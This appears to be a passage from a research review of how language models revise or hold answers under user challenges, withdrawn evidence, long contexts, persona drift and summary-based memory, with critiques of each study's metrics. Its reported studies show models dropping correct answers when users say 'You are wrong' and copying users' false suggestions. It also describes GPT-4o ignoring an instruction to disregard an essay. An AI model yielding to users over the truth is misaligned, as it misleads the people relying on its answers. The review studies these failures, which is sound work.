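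How far a model changes its answer also depends on how far the proposed answer is from its own, at least on moral questions. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented each dilemma again with a reminder of the model's rating and an argument for a different one. The models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way towards the proposed rating when it was one or two steps away, but only 7 to 24 per cent of the way when it was four or more steps away.

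The pattern remained after Wang and Koch adjusted for another model's ratings of how persuasive each argument was, so weaker arguments for distant ratings do not seem to explain it. The pattern mostly disappeared on a small set of factual questions, where Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the false answer at any distance. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so moving towards a nearby view is not an error in itself.

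In a second experiment, Wang and Koch inserted a rating the model had not given and described it as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. The same rating generally influenced the models more when it was presented as their own. This resembles the way Gemma kept to answers about latitude that it could see in its context, and it suggests that a false record of an earlier answer can influence a model more than it should. The result does not help predict which of two statements a model will keep when it really made both.

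### The cognitive dissonance experiments

What a model writes on request can also conflict with the opinion it would otherwise state. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method from psychology. People who write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's position afterwards, especially if they feel they chose to write it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which changing those beliefs can relieve.

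In their first experiment, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. After each essay, it rated Putin on four seven-point scales. The prompt introduced the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model not to base them on the essay. The average rating was still 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay and 1.03 below it after an unfavourable one.

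Lehr and colleagues recognised that the essay might simply make similar text more likely, which they call a context window effect. They argued that this effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice, so they ran a second experiment with 900 conversations. In half of them, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could "freely choose" but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations.

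| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between favourable and unfavourable essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one. About three quarters of the gap therefore appeared even when GPT-4o was told which essay to write, a situation in which people usually change their views little. Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays' quality to check whether GPT-4o had written better ones when offered a choice. Adjusting for those ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. They concluded that GPT-4o shows a functional analogue of a human self, but left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

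Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disagreed in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first experiment three times and added conditions in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings still moved toward the essay's position. The basic shift does not require the model to have written the essay, so it is hard to explain as dissonance between the model's behaviour and its beliefs.

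They did not repeat the experiment on choice, so their data do not challenge that result. They dispute its interpretation instead, arguing that everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context, which includes any offer of choice. This seems right. Lehr and colleagues predicted that a context effect would not depend on choice, but that follows only if the essay's tone is all that matters. In human writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician is more likely to admire that politician than someone ordered to do so. A model that continues text plausibly could therefore give a warmer rating after a voluntary essay without having anything like a self.

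In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

GPT-4o may also have learned from descriptions of the original experiments, since offering a choice while hinting at which essay would be more useful is standard wording in dissonance research. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reran several classic psychology experiments on language models and found signs of such recall. In Llama 70B, one effect fell from 46.2 to 3.8 per cent when the researchers changed the experiment's topic. In gpt-oss-120B, it fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 per cent, which is more consistent with a general tendency. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120B ignored a unanimous but wrong majority until the prompt named the famous study the setup was based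 on.

A useful next experiment would vary both whether the model is offered a choice and who writes the essay. If the offer of choice increased the shift even when the user supplied the essay, the wording alone would be enough to explain the result. Either way, the essay gave GPT-4o no new evidence about Putin, and the prompt had told the model to disregard it. The rating moved closer to the essay's position only because the model didn't follow that instruction.

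### Telling a model that it is wrong

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of unsupported challenges, the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered classification questions and then received one of five challenges. The models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but accuracy still fell because most first answers were right. The average loss was 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

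Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted how many right answers four models released in 2025 lost after a challenge, and how many wrong answers they corrected. Each model answered 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then received "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Lost / repaired | Right after "You are wrong!" | Lost / repaired |
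|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 9 / 10 | 49 | 93 / 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 2 / 7 | 166 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 72 / 6 | 114 | 30 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 6 / 12 | 77 | 14 / 18 |

When told that it was wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 71 per cent of its right answers and corrected 16 per cent of its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 8 per cent and corrected 35 per cent. GPT-5.2 abandoned more than twice as many right answers when questioned as when flatly contradicted. A contradiction should be the stronger reason to change an answer, because a question does not claim that the answer is wrong.

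The researchers sent the same challenge after every answer, right or wrong, so it contained no information about which answers were mistaken. A model could not have known that, so some loss of confidence would have been reasonable. But even a model that fully trusted the user had no reason to prefer any particular new answer. The scoring recorded only whether the second answer was right, so a model that withdrew its answer without giving another would also have lost the point.

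The study has no resampling baseline, so changes of three to six answers could be ordinary variation between runs. The missing baseline matters little for a loss of 82 right answers.

The study's certainty robustness score can mislead. It gives two points for a question the model answers correctly both before and after the challenge, one point if only one answer is right, and none if both are wrong. This makes it the average of the accuracy before and after the challenge, so it doesn't show the pattern of changes, although Saadat and Nemzer say it does. A model that started with 100 right answers and kept them all would get the same score as one that started with 100, lost 50 and corrected 50 wrong ones.

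The confidence score has a similar problem. It adds a model's stated confidence, from 1 to 100, when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795 points, which Saadat and Nemzer take as a sign that its confidence matched its accuracy. But it would have scored 13,800 with a stated confidence of 100 on every answer, including the 31 wrong ones. The score therefore cannot show that Gemini kept its answers because it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

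### Challenges that supply another answer

Unlike "You are wrong", the challenge "You are wrong, it was 1904" gives the model an answer to copy. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the criticism from the suggested answer. After an open model answered a short factual question, Tran asked it to answer again, agreed with it, told it the answer was wrong, or gave it a right or wrong alternative, sometimes without any criticism.

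Models changed their answers mainly because the user suggested an alternative. They adopted many of the right alternatives and many of the plausible wrong ones, whether or not the message criticised the first answer. A challenge that offered no alternative led models to abandon right answers but rarely to correct wrong ones. On two sets of questions, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B repeated the user's wording exactly in 70 to 91 per cent of the answers that changed from wrong to right, so those corrections look more like copying than recognising a mistake.

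Tran also followed up on 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked a second time. Asking up to three more times corrected two of them. Starting a new conversation or allowing the model to abstain corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the wording. The errors persisted in a new conversation, which suggests that they came from the weights and not from the visible first answer, so there was probably no better answer to elicit.

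Giving the models a retrieved sentence instead of a user's claim produced a similar pattern. A sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67 to 76 per cent of persistent errors. Across four models, a sentence without the right answer corrected at most 16 per cent of these errors and made up to 70 per cent of previously right answers wrong.

The wording of a false suggestion affects how often a model accepts it. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used questions that each model had answered correctly in two different wordings, so the right answer was available to it. They compared their standard contradiction, which named a specific false answer, with 12 alternatives that two authors had written before seeing any responses. The average acceptance rate for the alternatives was 29.0 percentage points lower for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, 22.3 lower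 for Llama 3.2 3B and 13.2 lower for Qwen 3.5 4B.

Acceptance rates also varied between individual wordings. With Qwen, they ranged from 22.2 points below the rate for the standard wording to 8.3 above it. Qwen had only 36 eligible questions, so these differences amount to eight fewer acceptances and three more. The rates for single wordings are rough, but the rate moved in the same direction for all three models with both authors' sets. An acceptance rate measured with only one wording may therefore depend as much on the wording as on the model.

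Models that accept a false answer under pressure also differ in how often they give the right one when asked again. In their main experiment, Dutta and colleagues applied up to four rounds of pressure, stopping once the model accepted the false answer, and then repeated the question in the same conversation. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the false answer on 62 of 67 questions, then gave the right answer all 62 times. Llama 3.2 3B accepted it on 300 of 313, then gave the right answer only 24 times. The DeepSeek model seems to have agreed with the user without adopting the false answer, while the Llama model usually carried it forward.

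The conversation was a major cause of Llama's persistence. A more tightly controlled test used 46 cases from a separate run where the model had accepted a false answer. It answered 16 correctly with the whole conversation in its context, and 42 when the context held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. Removing the conversation did not help larger and newer models in the same way. Six of them, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, accepted a false answer 87 times in total. They then answered correctly 79 times in the original conversation and 75 times in a new one.

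### Withdrawing a premise

Park and colleagues designed a task that shows how a reasoner should handle a withdrawn premise. A model must choose whichever of three candidates has priority, or the highest scorer if none does. A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5. B has priority, so the model should choose B. The user then writes, "Withdraw 'B has priority'." Nobody has priority any more, so the model should choose the highest scorer, which is still B.

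If C had been given priority instead, withdrawing it would change the right answer from C to B. Let E₀ be the original evidence, R the part that the user withdraws, and f the function that gives the right answer for a set of evidence. The remaining evidence is

E₁ = E₀ \ R.

The answer should change if and only if f(E₁) ≠ f(E₀). Withdrawing "B has priority" removes that sentence from the evidence without adding "B must not be chosen". A model that rules out B because of the withdrawal is treating the removal of a reason as a rejection of the conclusion it supported.

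Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Before evidence was withdrawn, all of them chose correctly every time. Afterwards, they were right 93.1 per cent of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7 per cent of the time when it should have stayed the same. The models could apply the scoring rule, since otherwise they would have failed in both cases. Many seem to have excluded the candidate who had lost priority and then compared the other two, and some of their written explanations describe doing this.

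In the experiments on visible earlier answers, models kept an answer that they could see in their own turn, but here they often dropped it, although it was just as visible. To see what the final answers depended on, the researchers blocked the last token of the input from drawing directly on selected parts of the conversation. In cases where the answer should stay, blocking the previous answer raised accuracy by 0.9 points, while blocking the original evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. This is only weak evidence, because information can still reach the last token through other tokens, but it does not suggest that the earlier answer caused the errors.

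The models behind these averages differed widely. Qwen3-14B was right in 17.1 per cent of the cases where the answer should stay the same and in all of those where it should change. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 91.1 per cent of the first group and 96.8 per cent of the second. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, however, Llama kept the right answer only 16.4 per cent of the time.

Asking for a brief written reason before the answer helped on all four tasks in the study.

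| Task | Should stay, answer only | Should stay, with reason | Should change, answer only | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI (tracking events in a story) | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter (deduction from rules) | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The figures are percentages of right answers, averaged over the ten models. Some of the low scores reflect problems that the models could not solve in the first place, since their initial accuracy was only 63.1 per cent on FOLIO and 52.7 per cent on ProofWriter. This explanation does not apply to choosing a candidate, where models dropped the right answer in a quarter of cases even when they gave a reason first.

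Instructions to reassess the evidence helped much less. Park and colleagues tested several on five of the models. Asking the models what the remaining evidence supported raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stay and 1.9 when it should change. Asking them to verify their previous answer raised accuracy by 0.8 points when the answer should stay and lowered it by 1.7 when it should change. On the candidate task, a general request to be accurate raised accuracy by 7.0 points, almost as much as the 8.6 points from the request to review the remaining evidence, so the specific advice about what to reconsider seems to have added little.

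Further training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained the same five models separately on each task, using 500 to 1,000 examples. In cases where the answer should stay the same, average accuracy rose by 31.5 to 53.2 percentage points, depending on the task. On the candidate task, every model reached at least 98.8 per cent.

A model could achieve such high scores without a general ability to reassess evidence. In the candidate task, the right answer after a withdrawal is always the candidate with the highest score, so a model could learn to pick that candidate and ignore everything else. Models trained on this task improved only slightly on the other tasks. When the answer should stay the same, they gained 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI. Llama-3.1-8B's score on FOLIO fell from 16.4 to 5.6 per cent.

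### Why some answers in a test should stay the same

In Park and colleagues' tests, the average score was 93.1 per cent when the answer should change, but this alone does not establish good reasoning. A model could score 100 per cent on those cases by always ruling out the candidate who had lost priority and choosing the better of the other two, but it would then score zero when the answer should stay the same. Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, scoring 100 per cent when the answer should change and 17.1 per cent when it should stay the same.

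A test needs both kinds of case so that a model cannot do well by always changing its answer or always keeping it. With equal numbers of each, either approach gives a score of at most 50 per cent. The two scores should also appear separately, because an average of 70 per cent could mean that a model handles both kinds moderately well or, as here, that it handles one kind well and the other badly.

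Tests that challenge a model's answers should also include both true and false suggestions, because a model can get a perfect score on false ones alone by ignoring the user. Dutta and colleagues therefore tested true claims as well as false ones, with and without evidence, on 115 cases in which one of three small models had earlier abandoned a correct answer under pressure. The models answered correctly 110 times after a true claim without evidence and 114 times after one with supporting evidence. They were right 7 times after a false claim without evidence, and 33 times when the false claim came with true evidence that contradicted it. The models were mostly following whatever the user claimed, so a test with only true claims would have made them seem highly responsive to correction.

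The researchers also tried a safeguard that asks the question again in new conversations whenever a model reverses its answer. If the model gives the same answer to two wordings of the question, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it abstains. With Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, this reduced persistent false answers from 2 to 0 out of 200. In a separate set of 200 cases where the user's correction was genuine, right answers fell from 163 to 0 because the new conversations no longer contained the correction.

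## How stated positions and persona change as a conversation grows

A model's answers can change over a long conversation even if nobody challenges them. Debates, documents and tool results stay in the context and can influence what the model says later. Researchers have measured this influence on a model's positions, such as a view on gun control, and on its persona, the character and manner it shows in its replies. Some changes are large, but few experiments compare them with the ordinary variation between repeated answers. A model's description of itself can stay the same while its behaviour changes.

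### Measuring a belief shift

To measure a belief shift, researchers ask a model a question, give it a task that adds text to its context, and then ask the question again. They compare p(y | x), the probability of answer y to question x, with p(y | x, c), the probability of the same answer with the added text c in context. To study behaviour, they replace the answer with an action, such as approving or refusing an application.

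Most researchers do not estimate these probabilities. They compare one answer from before the task with one from after it and report how often the two differ. Some answers will differ even if the task has no effect. If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability

2p(1 − p).

Two independent answers from the model that said "no" to the leap-year question 60 times in 100 would differ 48 per cent of the time, and for a yes-or-no question this figure can never exceed 50 per cent. A rate of change well above 50 per cent therefore shows that the task had an effect, but a lower rate means little without a resampling baseline.

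Finer measures have the same problem. *SPASM* (2026), which tests models playing simulated people, converts each answer into a vector and measures drift as its distance from the answer given before the conversation. Two differently worded answers are some distance apart even if they mean the same thing, so only the distance beyond what rewording alone produces counts as drift.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

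Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method with four tasks in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides of a question. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline requests that one model would answer and another would refuse, each run three times.

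In the other two tasks, no one tried to persuade the model. It either read up to 80,000 words of a political text, such as Marx's *Capital* or Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, or searched the web for material about it. Before and after, the model took a side on 51 political issues. To measure actions, the researchers asked what the model would do in a scenario or gave it simulated tools, such as those of a border official who must admit or refuse applicants. GPT-5-mini judged which side each action supported.

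The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of actions that did. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
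| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Geng and colleagues did not subtract ordinary variation from these figures, and they report no condition in which a model answered again without any conversation or after a neutral one of the same length. GPT-5's 72.7 per cent after persuasion is too high to be ordinary variation alone. Its 54.7 per cent after debate is less clear, because with about 180 comparisons the difference from 50 per cent could be chance. Ordinary variation may also have been unusually high in these two tasks, because the researchers chose questions on which different models had disagreed, and a single model's answers may well vary on such questions too.

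Models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100. After a debate, GPT-5's rating moved an average of 29.2 points away from the side it had first taken. This measure also includes ordinary variation. A model that answered 30 or 70 at random would move an average of 20 points away from its first side without any debate, because its second rating would either be the same or be 40 points closer to the other side.

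The reading results are easier to check because some of the research tasks can serve as a rough baseline. After researching Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* on the web, GPT-5 changed none of its 51 answers and Grok 4 changed four (8 per cent), so ordinary variation on these questions is probably small. After reading *Conservatism*, Grok 4 changed 51 per cent of its answers. Geng and colleagues also found that stated positions moved towards the politics of the text, which random variation would not produce. Grok 4's average change of 27.2 per cent probably includes several points of ordinary variation, but most of it looks like a real effect.

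The figures for actions are less convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 23 to 33 per cent of its actions after each of the 14 texts, including those by Marx, Machiavelli and Scruton. Because the rate varied so little between texts, it may mostly reflect variation in the model's choices or in GPT-5-mini's judgements.

### What changes the answers, and how quickly

During longer persuasion, the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. The persuasion technique affected the two models' stated positions but had no detectable effect on their actions.

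Geng and colleagues interpret this as a partial mismatch between belief and behaviour. The overall rates do not measure the size of this mismatch, because a model might change its stated position on some questions and its actions on others. Deciding which position an action expresses also takes judgement. In one dilemma about a street performance without permits, the model proposed letting it go ahead with noise limits, marshals and a cut-off time, and GPT-5-mini counted this compromise as support. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a model's actions will change by the same amount as its stated positions.

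The effect of reading more text depended on the text's politics. Models generally changed more answers as they went from reading 5,000 tokens of conservative texts to 20,000 and then 80,000. With progressive texts, they changed their answers early or not at all. The models' initial answers leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

Geng and colleagues tested which parts of a text shifted a model's political answers by blanking out the sentences most relevant to each question. Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading three conservative texts in full, 90 per cent when the 200 most relevant sentences were blanked out, and 90 per cent when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences. The researchers conclude that the broader framing caused the shift more than specific information did. But either part of the text was enough to produce the shift,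 so the test does not show which one caused it when the model read the full texts. Each figure also rests on only 30 answers.

The model's own writing may also have contributed. For the reading task, it had to summarise passages that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so its context then included a sympathetic summary it had written itself. GPT-4o's ratings of Vladimir Putin shifted similarly after it wrote essays about him.

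None of these shifts is necessarily a mistake, because a model that changes its view after reading relevant facts may be responding to evidence. The table shows how often the models shifted, but not how often they had a good reason to.

### Separating evidence from pressure

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a test designed to distinguish revision based on evidence from drift under conversational pressure. It measures how well a model follows a simulated user's changing beliefs, not how the model's own positions change, so the results are only indirect evidence about the model's own stability, but the method of comparison is still useful.

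The test contains 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, on health, politics, personal values and product preferences. From one session to the next, the user may keep the same view, revise it because of new evidence, or contradict an earlier statement. Other sessions nudge the user towards a different view without offering evidence. Human annotators score the user's position after each session on several scales from −1 to +1, and the model has to predict the scores. The test's three tracks cover consistency over time, detection of contradictions, and revision in response to evidence.

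The most informative of its four measures is the evidence sensitivity index:

ESI = (share of evidence sessions with an update) − (share of pressure sessions with an update).

The index is the share of cases in which a model updates after evidence minus the share in which it updates after pressure alone. An update is a change of more than 0.15 in the model's estimate. A model that always or never updates scores zero. Ordinary variation adds to both shares, so subtracting one from the other removes some of it. When the models could see five relevant earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, Gemini 1.5 Pro +0.58, GPT-4o +0.42 and the smallest Llama 3 model +0.19. All seven models tested, which are now old, updated more often after evidence than after pressure alone. The index does not measure whether they updated in the right direction.

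The other measures are how accurately a model follows a revision, how well it handles contradictions, and how well it resists drift. With earlier sessions available, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for revision and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between adapting to real changes and resisting false ones. Most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from GPT-4o. Among the other six models, those that score higher on revision also tend to score higher on resisting drift, with a correlation of 0.90.

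The drift score also cannot measure resistance to drift. It is one minus the average cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's actual position. If the user's position has not changed, the similarity is zero and the score is a perfect 1, however far the model's estimate has moved. If the user's position has changed slightly, the model loses points for following it. The apparent trade-off may therefore be partly an effect of the formula.

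Myakala and colleagues also say their results show that current models already reinforce users' beliefs. The simulated users' beliefs followed a preset schedule, so the tested models could not have influenced them.

### Persona in long working sessions

One explanation for persona drift is that a model's system prompt, the instructions at the start of its input, influences the model less as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several papers that support this explanation. If the explanation is right, a persona should fade gradually, but real working sessions do not always show that pattern.

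In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 long sessions of people using AI coding assistants. They compared 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns. At 12 points, they asked the model a personal question, such as its favourite programming language, in a copy of the context that they then discarded so that the question could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same questions after nonsense text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the cautious style of a standard assistant.

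For 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the nonsense text. In one example, the model said after the nonsense text that it had no preferences, but after the coding session it chose Python. The gap often appeared at the first measurement and did not grow steadily, which is evidence against gradual fading as the main explanation. Shuffled or unrelated sessions produced a similar gap, so this session's particular history was not the cause.

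Adding one short exchange that restated the expected behaviour restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested. Results with placebo exchanges suggest that much of this recovery was a general reset of tone. Such quick recovery fits a context effect. One weakness of the control is that nonsense text may itself make a model more guarded, which would exaggerate the gap.

In ordinary chat without tools, models that had the coding session in their context also wrote much longer replies and broke formatting instructions. Naming a favourite language, by contrast, may do no harm in a coding assistant.

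*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by contrast, found that coding conversations generally stayed stable. It tracked the internal activity of three open models along a direction associated with playing different roles, and detected drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy. Its models and measures differ from those in *ContextEcho*, and a model's internal activity during coding may not predict how it answers a personal question afterwards.

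### Steady self-reports and fading behaviour

Asking a model to describe itself may not reveal that its persona has drifted. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, told seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave them no persona. Each model described its working day over 18 turns to a neutral partner that only asked simple questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three of the seven models also rated the conversation so far, using the observer's version of the questionnaire and without seeing the persona instructions. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

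| Assigned persona | Self-report, turn 6 → turn 18 | Observers' rating, turn 6 → turn 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 → 15.3 | 1.4 → 1.8 |
| Low ADHD | 0.8 → 0.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| Moderate ADHD | 16.8 → 16.8 | 13.2 → 10.8 |
| High ADHD | 28.2 → 28.4 | 17.5 → 14.0 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but the observers saw the moderate and high personas fade. Their ratings of the high persona fell by between 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.5 points for GPT-5.1. If the observers in effect averaged over all the text so far, the persona faded more than the table shows. For the average to fall from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 after 18, the last 12 turns would have to average about 12.3.

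Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues offer other explanations for the decline. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the model fewer chances to show symptoms, the partner may have been too dull to draw them out, or the observers may have judged longer texts differently. The observers also agreed with each other less as the conversations grew longer. In a separate check, five psychologists gave ratings very close to the models', but they rated 20 single descriptions, not the long conversations.

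A simpler explanation for the steady self-reports is that the persona instructions were still in the context whenever the model filled in the questionnaire, so it could answer from the description without considering how it had behaved. The questionnaire also matched behaviour poorly for the models with no persona, which consistently reported a moderate level of ADHD, about 15 points, while the observers saw almost none. Consistent self-reports are therefore weak evidence of consistent behaviour.

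### Asking again in the same conversation and in a new one

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) compared persona agents' answers within a conversation with their answers after a reset. Persona agents are models that play invented or real people and can stand in for human participants in research. Each agent answered ten basic questions, such as its year of birth and number of children, and then 40 questions that probed its earlier replies. The interviewer then repeated the ten basic questions in the same conversation and, in a further test, in a new one.

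The table shows the average share of basic questions answered consistently, for ten personas from each source. Sixty-three people who took the same interview scored 0.94 within the conversation. They lost some points for replies such as "I already answered that".

| Source of the personas | Same conversation | New conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' descriptive personas | 0.98 | 0.82 |
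| Twin 2K 500 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The first three sources scored lower after the reset, so part of their consistency probably came from having the earlier answers in view. OpenCharacter did much better in a new conversation, which suggests the long interview had disrupted its answers. A conversation can therefore make a persona look more or less stable than it is. The comparison cannot fully separate these influences, because the reset removed both the earlier answers and the 40 probing questions.

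A good score after a reset does not show that the identity is in the weights either. The first five sources in the table all used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and gave it each persona through a prompt or retrieved text. The reset removed the earlier dialogue, but that description was still available in the new conversation.

An agent can also avoid contradicting itself by saying very little. Consistent LLM, which was trained to keep its personas consistent, avoided contradictions in 96 per cent of its replies, compared with 94 per cent for people, but it gave a real answer to only 20 per cent of the questions. Kim and colleagues therefore combine the two rates with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low. Consistent LLM scored 0.31 and people scored 0.90.

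Models can also contradict themselves when they have no assigned persona and no history. *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs* (de Lima Prestes, 2025) asked five small open models 21 questions, such as "Are you conscious?", ten times each in fresh conversations. One model, Hermes, said in one reply that it was a robot without feelings and in another that it was a human being with emotions. Mistral gave its correct name in one reply and called itself Katie in another.

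The contradiction rates are unreliable. A summary table gives 0 per cent for TinyLlama, while a chart of the same results implies about 30 per cent. The models are also old and small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Newer models can be much steadier in fresh conversations. In *Stable Personas*, the self-reports of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no persona had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on the 36-point scale, although DeepSeek V3.2's was 6.3.

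### Stable identities that make no sense

A persona can be stable even when it contradicts itself. In an experiment with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the system prompt gave the model an account of what it was, such as its weights, its character or the current conversation. Some accounts were deliberately contradictory, for example that the model's character both does and does not persist across conversations. The model then rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to keep its identity or switch to each of several others.

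Models assigned a contradictory identity usually rated keeping it above the alternatives. The assigned identity received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of assigned identity and available alternatives, and the second highest in the other 12. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 rated theirs highest in every combination, while the other three models did so less often.

On average, the models rated every coherent identity above its contradictory version, so they had not simply failed to recognise contradictions. Grok 4.3 criticised contradictions in the alternatives while describing its own contradictory prompt as consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed the contradictions in its own prompt but sometimes defended them as useful or set them aside as part of a test. Models given a contradictory identity rated other contradictory identities only slightly higher than they otherwise did, so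 they seem to have favoured the text in their own system prompt rather than contradiction in general.

The experiment measured a preference in a single reply, without error ranges, so it does not show that these identities would last through a long conversation. It does show that a model's preference for keeping an identity is not evidence that the identity is coherent. Testing coherence requires asking what follows from the model's claims and whether they can all be true, as *PICON* does with its probing questions.

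## Summaries used as memory

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation exceeds this limit, the software running the model usually replaces most of the history with a short summary, which is called compaction. A position the model took earlier can become firmer because the summary presents it as settled, or disappear because the summary omits it.

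### How compaction works

Most research on compaction concerns agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Let L be the size of the context window in tokens and n the length of the history. The software compacts the history once

n ≥ αL,

where α is a fraction that the developer sets. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual value at 0.90 to 0.95.

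The software then sends the history to a model with a fixed prompt that requests a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this procedure in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model already doing the task usually writes the summary, although a smaller and cheaper one can do it instead. The software replaces the old history with the summary, often keeps the original instructions and the latest messages, and the model continues from there. When the context fills up again, the next summary covers the previous summary and everything since. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

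The summarization prompt affects what the summary keeps. A prompt printed in *SuffiCE* (2026) has headings for the objective, history, pitfalls, progress and plan. It includes instructions to copy important names and values exactly, but to restate the objective "as you understand it rather than copying its wording". The resulting summary is partly a record of the earlier context and partly the model's interpretation of it. Summaries most often omit tool output, the exact wording of earlier messages, and the model's reasoning. In Pi, an open-source coding agent, the model that writes the summary never receives the earlier reasoning.

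The model receives the finished summary as ordinary text, sometimes with a note about where it came from. Pi announces that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Anthropic's Claude Code also tells the model that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript, but then asks it to carry on "as if the break never happened", according to Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*

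### How a summary can settle a question or reopen it

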